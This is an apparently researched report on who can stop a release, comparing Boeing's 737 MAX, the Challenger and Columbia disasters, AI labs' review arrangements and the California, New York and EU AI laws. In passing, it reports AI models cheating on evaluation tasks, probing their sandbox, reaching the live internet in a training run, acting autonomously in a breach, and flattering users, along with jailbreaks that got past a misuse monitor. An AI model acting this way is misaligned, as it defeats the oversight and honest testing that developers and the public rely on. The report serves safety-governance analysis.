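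Boeing developed the 737 MAX in a hurry to compete with a new Airbus. It added software called MCAS that could automatically push the aircraft's nose down, and a single faulty sensor could trigger the original version. A Lion Air flight crashed in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, killing 346 people in all. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists five causes that the congressional inquiry identified, including production pressure and "conflicted representation", which refers to the position of the authorised representatives.

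According to the passage quoted by AirInsight, the inquiry documented several cases in which representatives failed to tell the FAA things that could have made the aircraft safer, though some had raised their concerns inside Boeing. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* also covers a survey that Boeing ran among its representatives in 2016, while the MAX was being certified. Of those who answered, 39% had perceived potential undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The FAA sent Boeing two letters of investigation about possible pressure on these staff, in June 2019 and March 2020 (Claims Journal, 2020).

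Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020) quotes the House inquiry's finding that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing". Those experts were public employees and had objected, so who paid the reviewers does not fully explain what went wrong. The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote the inquiry's report, so some of its language may be harsher than a joint report's would have been.

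Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It kept delegation but changed the terms:

- The FAA must approve each new representative, where previously the company had made the choice.
- Representatives get an FAA adviser whom they can contact directly, without going through their managers.
- A supervisor who interferes with a representative's work for the FAA can face a civil penalty.
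- Before delegating work on certain critical design features, the FAA has to check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react.

Boeing still pays the representatives. In February 2024 an expert panel set up under the Act found that Boeing's reorganisation of the unit had left less room for interference, but that managers could still retaliate, particularly through pay and the ranking that decides who is laid off first. Being able to contact the regulator directly makes it easier to report a problem, but employees may still keep quiet to protect their pay.

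### The night before the Challenger launch

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the Space Shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. The forecast was for a night well below freezing, and the engineers feared that the rubber rings in the joints between each booster's sections would be too stiff to seal in time. The coldest previous launch, at 53°F (12°C), had seriously damaged the seals, and the engineers recommended waiting until it was at least that warm.

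NASA's managers attacked Thiokol's argument against launching during a telephone conference. The evidence was patchy, and a launch in warm weather had damaged seals too. One manager said he was appalled by the recommendation, and another asked whether Thiokol expected him to wait until April. Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about half an hour. Two of the engineers kept arguing against the launch. The senior manager in the room then told Robert Lund, the head of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, agreed to recommend launching without polling the engineers.

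Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the new recommendation, so a manager in Utah signed it. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, and all seven people on board died.

The NASA manager who was appalled had also said he would not launch against Thiokol's advice, which gave the contractor something close to a veto. A review that can block a launch can therefore fail without anyone overruling the reviewer, if the reviewer can be persuaded to change its position. NASA was also Thiokol's customer, which probably made it harder for Thiokol to hold out.

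The burden of proof had also shifted. Lund told the presidential inquiry that Thiokol normally had to show that the shuttle was ready to fly, but that night it was trying to prove that it was not. The engineers' data were too weak to prove that, though under the usual rule the same weakness would have been a reason to wait.

### Normalization of deviance

*The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, attributes the shuttle accident to a gradual acceptance of damage over the preceding years, rather than to managers gambling with lives, as the popular story has it. Hot gas first damaged a seal in 1981, on the shuttle's second flight, although the design did not allow for any such damage. Engineers studied the problem, decided there was enough safety margin, and the shuttle flew again safely. They did the same when worse damage appeared, and each safe flight became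 part of the case for approving the next.

Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. People depart from a standard, nothing bad happens, and the departure gradually becomes the new standard. Most of them believe they are following the rules, and on paper they often are, so the process is hard to stop by looking for rule-breakers.

The reasoning is weak because a run of successes reveals little about the risk of a rare disaster. Challenger was lost on the shuttle program's 25th mission. If every launch had a 4% chance of disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would still be 0.96²⁴, or about 38%. Those flights were good evidence that most launches would succeed, but they could not show that the shuttle was safe enough to carry people.

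Safety testing at AI developers could weaken in the same way. A company might shorten its tests for one model, see no harm, and treat the shorter period as normal for the next one. Testing times alone don't show that this has happened. It would help to know whether the company decided beforehand that the shorter test was enough, or inferred it afterwards because no disaster followed.

### Columbia and the independent technical authority

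In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam struck the space shuttle Columbia's wing during launch. The design rules did not allow foam to come off and hit the shuttle, but it had done so on many flights, and NASA had come to regard it as a maintenance problem. Engineers asked for pictures of the wing in orbit so that they could assess the damage. Managers refused, partly because nobody had shown that the damage was serious, even though the engineers needed the pictures to find out. Columbia broke up on its return on 1 February, killing its crew of seven.

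The Challenger inquiry had criticised a "silent safety" system that lacked staff, independence and authority, so the Columbia Accident Investigation Board expected to find a vigorous safety organisation. Instead it found overconfident managers who deferred to cumbersome regulations rather than the fundamentals of safety. NASA was also trying to launch a section of the International Space Station by February 2004, and had given managers a screensaver that counted down to the deadline.

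The board's main organisational remedy was an independent technical authority. According to the text reproduced by Spaceflight Now, this body would set the shuttle's technical standards, decide what counted as an anomaly, and independently verify that the shuttle was ready to launch. Only it could grant waivers, which are formal permissions to depart from a standard. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," said Stephen Turcotte, a board member, as quoted by Warwick.

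This design addresses Vaughan's problem fairly directly. A programme manager who grants a waiver gets to launch on time, but the technical authority gains nothing from the launch. Keeping all the waivers in one place also makes it easier to notice that the same exception has come up 20 times. However, the authority's own staff can still get used to a danger, and they may know the hardware less well than the people who work on it every day.

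NASA carried out part of this. By March 2004 it had created the NASA Engineering and Safety Center, which it described as providing independent testing, analysis and review. It also set up technical authorities outside the shuttle programme's chain of command. According to BTW Media, an independent group judged that NASA had met 12 of the 15 recommendations due before the next flight. NASA flew in July 2005 anyway. The shuttle shed another large piece of foam, from a different part of the tank, and NASA stopped flights again.

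The new system faced a harder test in June 2006, when NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both voted against the next launch because of the remaining foam risk. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. They did not appeal, since the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged, and the flight ended safely. The independent reviewers therefore had no veto, but their objection reached the head of the agency under their own names, and Griffin had to take public responsibility for the decision. In 1986, by contrast, NASA's most senior launch officials never learned that Thiokol's engineers had objected. Still, a launch that goes ahead against advice and ends well is the kind of event that Vaughan warned about.

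### How far this applies to AI

AI developers most resemble NASA, which both set the schedule for its own flights and judged their safety. They also pay their own safety reviewers, as Boeing paid its representatives, but Boeing's representatives had legal duties to a regulator. The FDA is less similar because its reviewers work for the government and Congress imposed their deadline, whereas an AI company's leaders usually choose the launch date and could move it.

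The older fields also know much better what they are testing for. A drug reviewer who asks for another month can usually name the trial data that need another look. When GPT-5.6 Sol kept cheating on METR's tasks, another month might not have settled how capable it was. This affects the burden of proof. It was reasonable to ask Thiokol to show that the seals worked in the cold, because engineers could test that. If a company had to prove that a model would never misbehave, it might never release anything, so the standard has to be one that some model could meet.

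No one could yet repeat Carpenter's drug study with AI models. He had data on hundreds of drugs, including a dated decision for each and years of safety records. AI companies have released far fewer frontier models, often replace them within months, and rarely publish the date a review ended.

Finally, mistakes in AI are sometimes easier to undo, as OpenAI showed when it withdrew the flattering GPT-4o update. That is a fair reason for a company to accept more uncertainty before making a small change to a model on its own servers.

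## Company arrangements that let reviewers stop a release

OpenAI's leaders can overrule its Safety Advisory Group (SAG), which only makes recommendations, much as NASA's administrator could overrule the agency's chief engineer and head of safety when they voted against a shuttle launch in 2006. Other people at OpenAI and Anthropic have the power to refuse, but most can use it only on training runs or in special circumstances.

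| Reviewer | Who can overrule it | If the review is unfinished | Has it stopped anything? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's SAG (releases) | The chief executive or a delegate | Leaders can decide without it | No known case |
| Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board (releases) | Probably the full board | The launch does not have to wait | Its chair testified to two formal requests for delay |
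| Senior OpenAI leaders (training runs) | Unclear | The run should not start or continue | No known case |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (releases) | Unclear | The officer has to approve first, but outside review can follow | No known case |
| Anthropic's board and Long-Term Benefit Trust (decisions that rest on rivals' risks) | Nobody, though the board can change the policy | They have to approve first | No known case |
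| Google's review councils (plans for dangerous models, 2025 rules) | Unclear | Unclear | No known case |

Several answers are unclear because companies tend to name the people who approve a decision without adding what happens if those people disagree.

### The committee on OpenAI's board

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is better placed than its Safety Advisory Group (SAG) to stop a launch, because the committee's members are directors and do not work for the chief executive. Under the company's Preparedness Framework, however, a launch goes ahead unless the committee or the full board intervenes. If the committee heard about a problem the evening before a launch, it would have only hours to meet, understand the evidence and act.

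In October 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed OpenAI to restructure on certain conditions. *OpenAI Report Card*, a website run by critics of the deal, describes the memorandum that OpenAI signed with California. The original nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the new for-profit company. The Foundation had to give the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) proper staff and resources and, within a year, appoint another director who would sit only on the nonprofit's board. It chose Paul Christiano, who has a background in AI safety, about six weeks before the deadline.

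Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, where they have obligations to investors, who may lose money when a launch is delayed. The exceptions are Christiano and Zico Kolter, who chairs the SSC. The site suggests that OpenAI timed Christiano's appointment for publicity after the Hugging Face breach, though this is hard to prove either way. A more serious problem is that two directors can raise an objection but cannot win a vote of the full board.

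Critics also doubt that the committee has enough staff. Directors work part-time, so someone else has to go through the test results for them. If only the launch team does this, the committee depends on what that team chooses to pass on. OpenAI's directors were in a similar position in 2022, when they depended on Altman for news of the joint safety board.

### A veto over training

OpenAI's clearest veto applies to training. On 28 September 2026 the company published guidelines for large reinforcement learning runs, which call for a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the run is safe enough. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report, describes the procedure:

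1. The training team writes the safety case. It covers how the team will discourage bad behaviour in training, contain the model and monitor it.
2. Another employee writes a "dissent report", which looks for holes in the argument and gives a separate assessment of the risk.
3. The training team responds to the dissent report.
4. Senior leaders review the safety case. They include the head of research or a vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.

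Individual vetoes prevent the other reviewers from outvoting the head of safety. The dissent report is also useful because it makes criticism part of somebody's job. At Thiokol in 1986, the engineers who kept arguing against the Challenger launch had to volunteer for that unpleasant role. However, all the reviewers are senior company staff, and at least one runs the research under review. The chief executive might also be able to override a veto or replace the person who cast it.

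The guidelines would hold the leaders of a training run accountable for its safety case in their performance reviews. IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) reports that OpenAI had begun implementing the recommendations. OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings new complexity.

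Under the guidelines, a run should also pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. That rule would not have helped on 20 September, when an agent in training reached the live internet, because somebody had acknowledged the alert and the run continued. According to 日本時事新聞, the monitoring system caught the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but it took about two and a half hours to stop the work. OpenAI has since adopted a better default, under which the work stops automatically when monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, so staff can investigate without first having to argue for a pause.

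### Reviews between stages

In November 2026, OpenAI described stage reviews that take place before staff use a model and again before its release. 日本時事新聞 reports that the company may stop training or hold back the release if the evidence falls short. On a strict reading, an unfinished review would also delay the next stage, because the model has not yet passed. But the SAG still appears to be advisory in these reviews, so leadership probably decides whether the evidence is good enough.

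The SAG can only advise on releases, but it has more authority over what OpenAI discloses. Any employee can propose that the company publish a safety incident, and if staff disagree, the SAG decides.

OpenAI has withdrawn a model at the staff-use stage at least once. The model was built for long tasks, and OpenAI reported that it often kept looking for ways around the limits of its isolated environment, whereas earlier models had given up. The checks before staff use had let the model through, a gap that the blocking alignment test for GPT-6 Astra could close.

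### Outside assessors at OpenAI

In September 2026 Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named the first four organisations to work inside the company.

| Organisation | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert the methods that keep them aligned and under control | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
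| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating for reward | Six weeks from early December, with a public report |

These assessors will start much earlier than most outside testers have. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, because the problem arose long before release. Some dangers also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every use of a model, and a tester who has only the model cannot check those procedures.

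The access is still narrower than Altman promised. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This could discourage the employees assessors most need to hear from. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist yet for this work and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

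Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms. Transluce's staff can examine a handful of models, including at least one that only OpenAI uses, and can read the models' raw reasoning, selected tests and safety case documents. They can request more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI also vets the staff Transluce sends for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce accepts no payment and will report which requests OpenAI refused.

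Disputes go first to Transluce's contact at OpenAI, and can then go to executives and the SSC. Transluce can also approach the SSC directly. This may be its most useful right, because it can raise a concern with people outside management without an executive's permission.

Rules on publication are tighter. OpenAI can request redactions from Transluce's report, but Transluce may disclose whether the redactions affected its conclusions. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes similar terms for Apollo. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can disclose when OpenAI declines to confirm something. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls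 Apollo's right to explain its own limits an essential part of the pilot.

None of the four is known to have the power to stop a release. If Transluce found that a test for deception did not work on an unreleased model, outsiders could not press for a delay, because Transluce is not allowed to publish results about a model that only OpenAI uses. The SSC receives the unredacted findings and could ask for a delay. The assessors' influence before a launch therefore depends heavily on how closely the committee reads their work and how willing it is to act on it. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that such assessments "may not amount to much" if they have little influence on decisions.

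Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter *Don't Worry About the Vase*, called the four good choices and was glad that OpenAI had started voluntarily. But he thought that the terms fell short of Altman's promise and that Goodfire's part looked like contract work for OpenAI. He also relayed a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but the possibility of a sale could make it harder for any assessor to be impartial.

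### Anthropic's two approvals

Anthropic regularly assesses the dangers from its models in Risk Reports. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the employee in charge of carrying out its safety policy, must both approve each report. Together they decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for training and release. Because the chief executive is one of the two, only the RSO can refuse independently. The policy has no procedure for a disagreement between them.

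The RSO's other duties include proposing changes to the policy, interpreting it, overseeing its resources and receiving complaints that the company has broken it. One person with all these duties will know the policy well, but will sometimes have to judge the results of their own decisions.

The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust normally receive the Risk Report after the two executives have approved it. The board and the Trust must also approve it if marginal risk, the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger from other developers' models, plays a "major role" in the decision to go ahead. Either body can therefore block a release that relies on the kind of argument a company under competitive pressure will find most tempting. However, someone has to decide whether the argument played a major role, and the Responsible Scaling Officer is in charge of interpreting the policy.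 An executive who wanted to avoid the extra approvals could present the risk as low in absolute terms.

The company can launch a model before its next full Risk Report, which may be months away. But if it considers the model significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis of the new model at release. For a model that only staff use, it must publish the analysis within 30 days of determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds.

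Outside review can also finish too late to affect a decision. Anthropic sends the report to reviewers within a week of giving it to the board and the Trust, and asks for public comments within 30 days. It hopes that the review will eventually finish before the board and the Trust consider the report. The review is required only if the report covers a model past the threshold for automated AI research and omits information that an outside researcher would need to judge the risk. The Trust can request a review in other cases. Anthropic told investors in November that it had met the threshold, so the rule will probably apply soon.

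A reviewing organisation must not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the people doing the work and their superiors must not have close personal relationships with anyone there. The Trust has to approve the choice of reviewers. Reviewers must protect confidential information but may otherwise publish criticism of the report and of Anthropic's conduct.

Anthropic's staff can anonymously report possible violations of its Responsible Scaling Policy, and can choose someone other than the Responsible Scaling Officer to receive the report. If the complaint is about that officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. Anthropic promises to investigate reports, to protect people from retaliation and to tell the board every quarter about all reports, including those it could not substantiate. It must notify the board promptly if it substantiates a report that involves a serious safety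 risk.

Such a system would have helped the two OpenAI employees who warned about monitoring in 2026, because executives could not have kept their complaint from the board indefinitely. The complaint might still have reached the board too late. If an employee reports a missing test a week before launch, Anthropic has to investigate promptly, but the policy doesn't require it to delay the launch until the investigation is finished.

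About once a year, Anthropic also pays an outside organisation to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether its decisions were right. This narrow scope makes the result harder to dispute, because the auditor can confirm that the RSO approved a release without having to judge the model.

In April 2026 Anthropic was still keeping Claude Mythos Preview from the general public, and in November it postponed training its next model. Neither decision is known to have started with a refusal by the RSO.

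### Google DeepMind's councils

Google DeepMind's 2025 rules required the company to draw up a response plan when a model reached an alert threshold, a test result that warned of dangerous ability. "Appropriate corporate governance bodies" had to approve the plan. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) quotes the rules' examples of these bodies, which included Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council and Google's Trust & Compliance Council.

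Approval by a council could be stronger than advice from OpenAI's SAG, because Google could not carry out its plan for dealing with a danger without that approval. But the wording joined the three bodies with "and/or", so approval from one might be enough, and Google could presumably choose which. The councils also approved the response plan, not the launch date. A rule about response plans would not have stopped Google from releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro before the UK AI Security Institute received it.

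### Testing the proposals against the cases

A default that blocks release until the reviewer signs would have helped most with Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India. If Microsoft's servers had required a recorded approval before serving the model to anyone outside, nobody could have started the test without approval by oversight or by treating it as an upgrade, only by deliberately bypassing the lock. The default would have helped less with GPT-4o in 2024, because OpenAI's staff finished their tests in the week they had. It would have made a difference only if a reviewer had been willing to withhold a signature and ask for more time.

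Internal auditors check whether a company followed its own procedures, and they usually report to the board rather than to the managers whose work they examine. An auditor at OpenAI in 2022 could have compared the date of the joint board's approval with the date users in India got access. The auditor could also have found that the joint board had approved only one GPT-4 enhancement, although Altman had reportedly told the directors it had approved three. But an audit would have found little wrong with the 2025 update that made the model flatter users, because OpenAI had no rule that let testers' doubts stop a launch. Audits also tend to come after a release, so they mainly affect the next one.

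The employees who warned about monitoring wrote to executives who were trying to keep the tests on schedule. A reviewer who reports to the SSC could have taken the same warning to people who had no launch date to meet. Boeing's experience suggests that a separate reporting line is not enough while managers still control the reviewer's pay, because employees may decide not to use it.

Requiring a safety case moves the burden of proof from the reviewer to the people who want to release the model. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. Under such a requirement, an executive could no longer release a model merely because the reviewer had failed to prove it dangerous. Thiokol's engineers lost their argument because they could not meet that burden. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins,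 Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe "in a given context". By that definition, a safety case for staff use does not justify public release, so each stage needs its own argument.

In the September incident, the assumption about containment in OpenAI's safety case for the run proved false, while its other assumption, about monitoring, proved true. The safety case did not prevent the failure, but because OpenAI had written its assumptions down, it could tell which one had failed and which other runs relied on it. Without a critic, a safety case can easily become a justification for a decision the company has already made, so OpenAI's dissent report is probably as important as the safety case.

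Writing down the reasons for overruling a reviewer takes little effort. OpenAI already documents why it considers a model's remaining risk acceptable, including the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning might fail. It could add the reviewer's objection in the reviewer's own words, and have the person who overruled it sign the document and send it to the board before launch. Under this rule, an executive would have had to write in April 2025 that expert testers thought the GPT-4o update felt slightly off, but that users in the trial liked it. A reader might then have asked whether OpenAI had trained the update on the same kind of user approval.

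A minimum test period protects testers from a launch date set without consulting them. The 20 working days in the EU's code of practice would be an obvious starting point. But the period has to begin when testers receive something close to the final model, with the access they need, and restart if the company trains the model substantially further. Otherwise a company could meet the minimum by giving testers an obsolete checkpoint. A fixed period would be wasteful for small updates, and companies might treat it as the most testers should ask for. It would be better to let testers extend the period when they can name a result that needs investigation.

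Reviewers also need job protection. OpenAI's leaders appoint the SAG's members for one-year terms, so a member who objects to a release may not be reappointed. Longer terms, with removal only by the board, would make it safer to object. Financial incentives are harder to remove. A company can avoid linking a reviewer's bonus to launches, but a reviewer who owns its shares still gains if a launch goes well. Anthropic bars its outside reviewers from having a financial interest in the company but sets no such rule for the RSO. A reasonable compromise would be to give reviewers shares they cannot sell for several years, since a dangerous release could also reduce the shares' value.

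### Objections to a veto

A company can make a veto ineffective by giving it to an agreeable person or by wearing down whoever holds it. Thiokol had something close to a veto over the Challenger launch, but changed its advice under pressure from its customer, NASA. Giving several people separate vetoes makes this harder, but only if someone other than the chief executive appoints at least one of them. A veto holder could also block a release for bad reasons, such as a dispute with another department, so the board should be able to lift a veto if it first gives its reasons in writing and lets the reviewer respond.

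Requiring reviewers to approve every change can delay urgent fixes. If a committee had needed to approve the withdrawal of the flattering GPT-4o update, users would have had the faulty model for longer. A narrow exception can prevent such delays. A company should be able to withdraw a model, restore a version that reviewers have already approved or tighten a safeguard without prior approval, and explain the decision afterwards. A new version that fixes one fault and adds new abilities should go through the full review, because otherwise a company could avoid review by calling any launch an urgent fix.

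The hardest objection to answer is that letting reviewers stop a release shifts the pressure to earlier decisions. If a bad test result can stop a launch, executives have more reason to pressure the people who design the tests, set the thresholds or decide which models the rule covers. They may also let staff use a model for months before releasing it to the public, although staff use has its own dangers. OpenAI's reviews between stages are a sensible response, as is having outsiders examine training.

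However, each new gate also creates a new deadline. The executives who turned down the two employees' request for better monitoring wanted to keep a test on schedule, well before any release review could have begun. A veto held only by reviewers of finished models would have come too late to prevent the breach. Someone at the testing stage needed the power to delay the tests until the monitoring was working.

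## Laws that tie release to review

A company that gives its reviewers the power to delay a release can also take that power away. Since January 2026, California has made this harder to do quietly by requiring large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. New York will require much the same from January 2027, and the European Union has its own rules. None of these laws requires a developer to get official approval before releasing a model.

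| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| Who has the main duties | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, if yearly revenue exceeds $500 million | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Providers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
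| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Whistleblowers | Protects staff who work on serious risks | No provision | General EU whistleblower law applies |

### California and New York

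California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a large developer must write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten topics, including how it reviews risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively in-house.

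The developer chooses the framework's thresholds, safeguards and final decision-maker. A framework that let the chief executive overrule every reviewer would probably satisfy the law, as long as the company described this and kept to it.

California requires large developers to publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results before or when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. They must also state how far outside evaluators were involved. They can include all this in a system card. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework concentrates on much larger disasters.

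This rule would have made Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro unlawful, if the model was large enough to be covered. Under SB 53, a company releases a model when it makes it available to a third party for use, whatever the company calls the launch. The law exempts access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model, but that exception could hardly have applied to hundreds of millions of free users. Companies have more freedom with updates, because each developer sets out in its own framework how it decides whether a model has changed enough to need a new report.

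California's SB 53 sets no minimum testing period and no standard for how safe a model must be. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI's report on a coding model, describes six universal jailbreaks that testers used to get past the monitor guarding the model against misuse in cyberattacks. OpenAI promised to fix them but, given its other safeguards, decided not to delay the launch. That may have been sensible, but SB 53 has no standard by which a state official who disagreed could have judged the decision.

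An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024 and then convened a working group to draft a policy for frontier models, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025).

The duty to report incidents is also narrow. Most of the definition of an incident covers only events that cause death, injury or catastrophic damage. A company must also report a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face breach is not known to have hurt anyone, so OpenAI's duty to report it would have depended on whether the models used deception and what the test was meant to provoke.

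New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is now very similar to California's law. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025, she complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". She later signed amendments that brought the two laws closer, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The final version dropped the third-party audits and whistleblower protections in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

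The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, goes further than California's in a few places. A developer must describe its procedures "in detail", and an office within the state's financial regulator can write rules that require more reporting. The office can charge developers for its running costs, so it should be able to afford some staff.

New York also bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. This is formally a condition of release, but the statement mostly covers ownership and contact details, and a company could complete it without ever testing the model.

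### The European Union

The EU's AI Act comes closer to a standard set by government. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The duty to reduce risks applies even if a company removes that commitment from its own framework. The European Commission can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, though it does not approve models before release.

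The Act leaves much of the detail to a Code of Practice, which companies may sign to show that they comply. Signatories set criteria in advance for how much risk is acceptable and agree to go ahead with a model only if it meets them. They also send the EU's AI Office a report on each model. As in California, the company still writes the criteria, but an official can question those criteria and read evidence that the public never sees.

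The Code gives 20 working days as a guide to how long is adequate for most outside evaluations, not as a fixed minimum. A tester who received a model for three days could cite this figure to ask for more time, but the company would not necessarily have broken the Code, since some tests need less time.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect. It was the first model the company treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI was not certain that the model had reached this threshold, but the model had passed all three of the company's warning tests, so OpenAI applied safeguards against misuse as a precaution.

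Within days the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by leaving out another safeguard that its framework required. The safeguard concerned misalignment, such as a model that deceives staff, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do. Nolan (2026) reported the allegation and OpenAI's response in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

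For a model rated High in cybersecurity, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards of a High standard "against misalignment (Appendix C.2) for large-scale internal deployment". This requirement does not mention how independently the model can work. But the next column, which explains the danger, warns that a model that also has "a Long-range Autonomy capability" could get past OpenAI's isolation and monitoring.

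The Midas Project read the requirement literally, so a High rating alone made the safeguards necessary. OpenAI read it together with the explanation beside it, and concluded that the safeguards were needed only if the model could also carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction. In the system card, OpenAI called its wording "ambiguous" and promised to make its intended meaning clearer in future versions.

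Another passage of the framework supports the Midas Project's case, though not decisively. The entry on long-range autonomy calls for a safeguards report on misalignment if a model has "High or Critical capabilities in any of the Tracked Categories". Read literally, this would cover GPT-5.3-Codex and OpenAI's earlier models rated High in biology. However, the sentence appears under that entry's heading "Potential response", so OpenAI could argue that it applies only to autonomous models.

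The Midas Project has the better case on the wording alone, because OpenAI could easily have written a second condition into the requirement. But OpenAI's reading fits the purpose of the rule, because a model that loses track of its task after ten minutes is unlikely to sabotage a research programme, however good it is at hacking.

Even on OpenAI's reading, somebody had to decide whether the model lacked long-range autonomy. The company had no robust test for this, so it relied on substitute tests and expert judgement, including that of the SAG. The outside evidence in the system card was mixed. Irregular, a testing company, found that the model solved none of the challenges in a benchmark of multi-stage cyberattacks. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that the model was still producing new results after tens of hours of analysis. OpenAI had treated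 the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that level of capability, but it did not take the same precaution over autonomy.

The interpretation mattered because OpenAI did not have the safeguards ready. It monitored its staff's use of the model only after the fact, and acknowledged that this would not be adequate for a safeguards report on internal use. Because the disputed line applied to internal use rather than public release, OpenAI might have needed the safeguards before any customer saw the model.

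OpenAI told Nolan that it was "confident in our compliance" with SB 53. The California attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no official finding on the complaint is publicly known.

The argument resumed in July, after the Hugging Face breach. Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...* that the models involved had operated independently for days. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, asked where the safeguards were now that a model clearly had long-range autonomy. The breach is not evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex could have done the same, but the later models seem to have needed the safeguards on either reading. OpenAI said it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and its board's safety committee.

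The same article called the Preparedness Framework voluntary. OpenAI does choose what goes into it, but since January California law has required the company to follow what it publishes.

California has taken legal action over the later incidents. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced at the end of September that the state had subpoenaed OpenAI for information in its investigation of the Hugging Face breach. The department's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) reports that the state sued in mid-November, alleging that OpenAI had misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The court has not yet ruled on these allegations.

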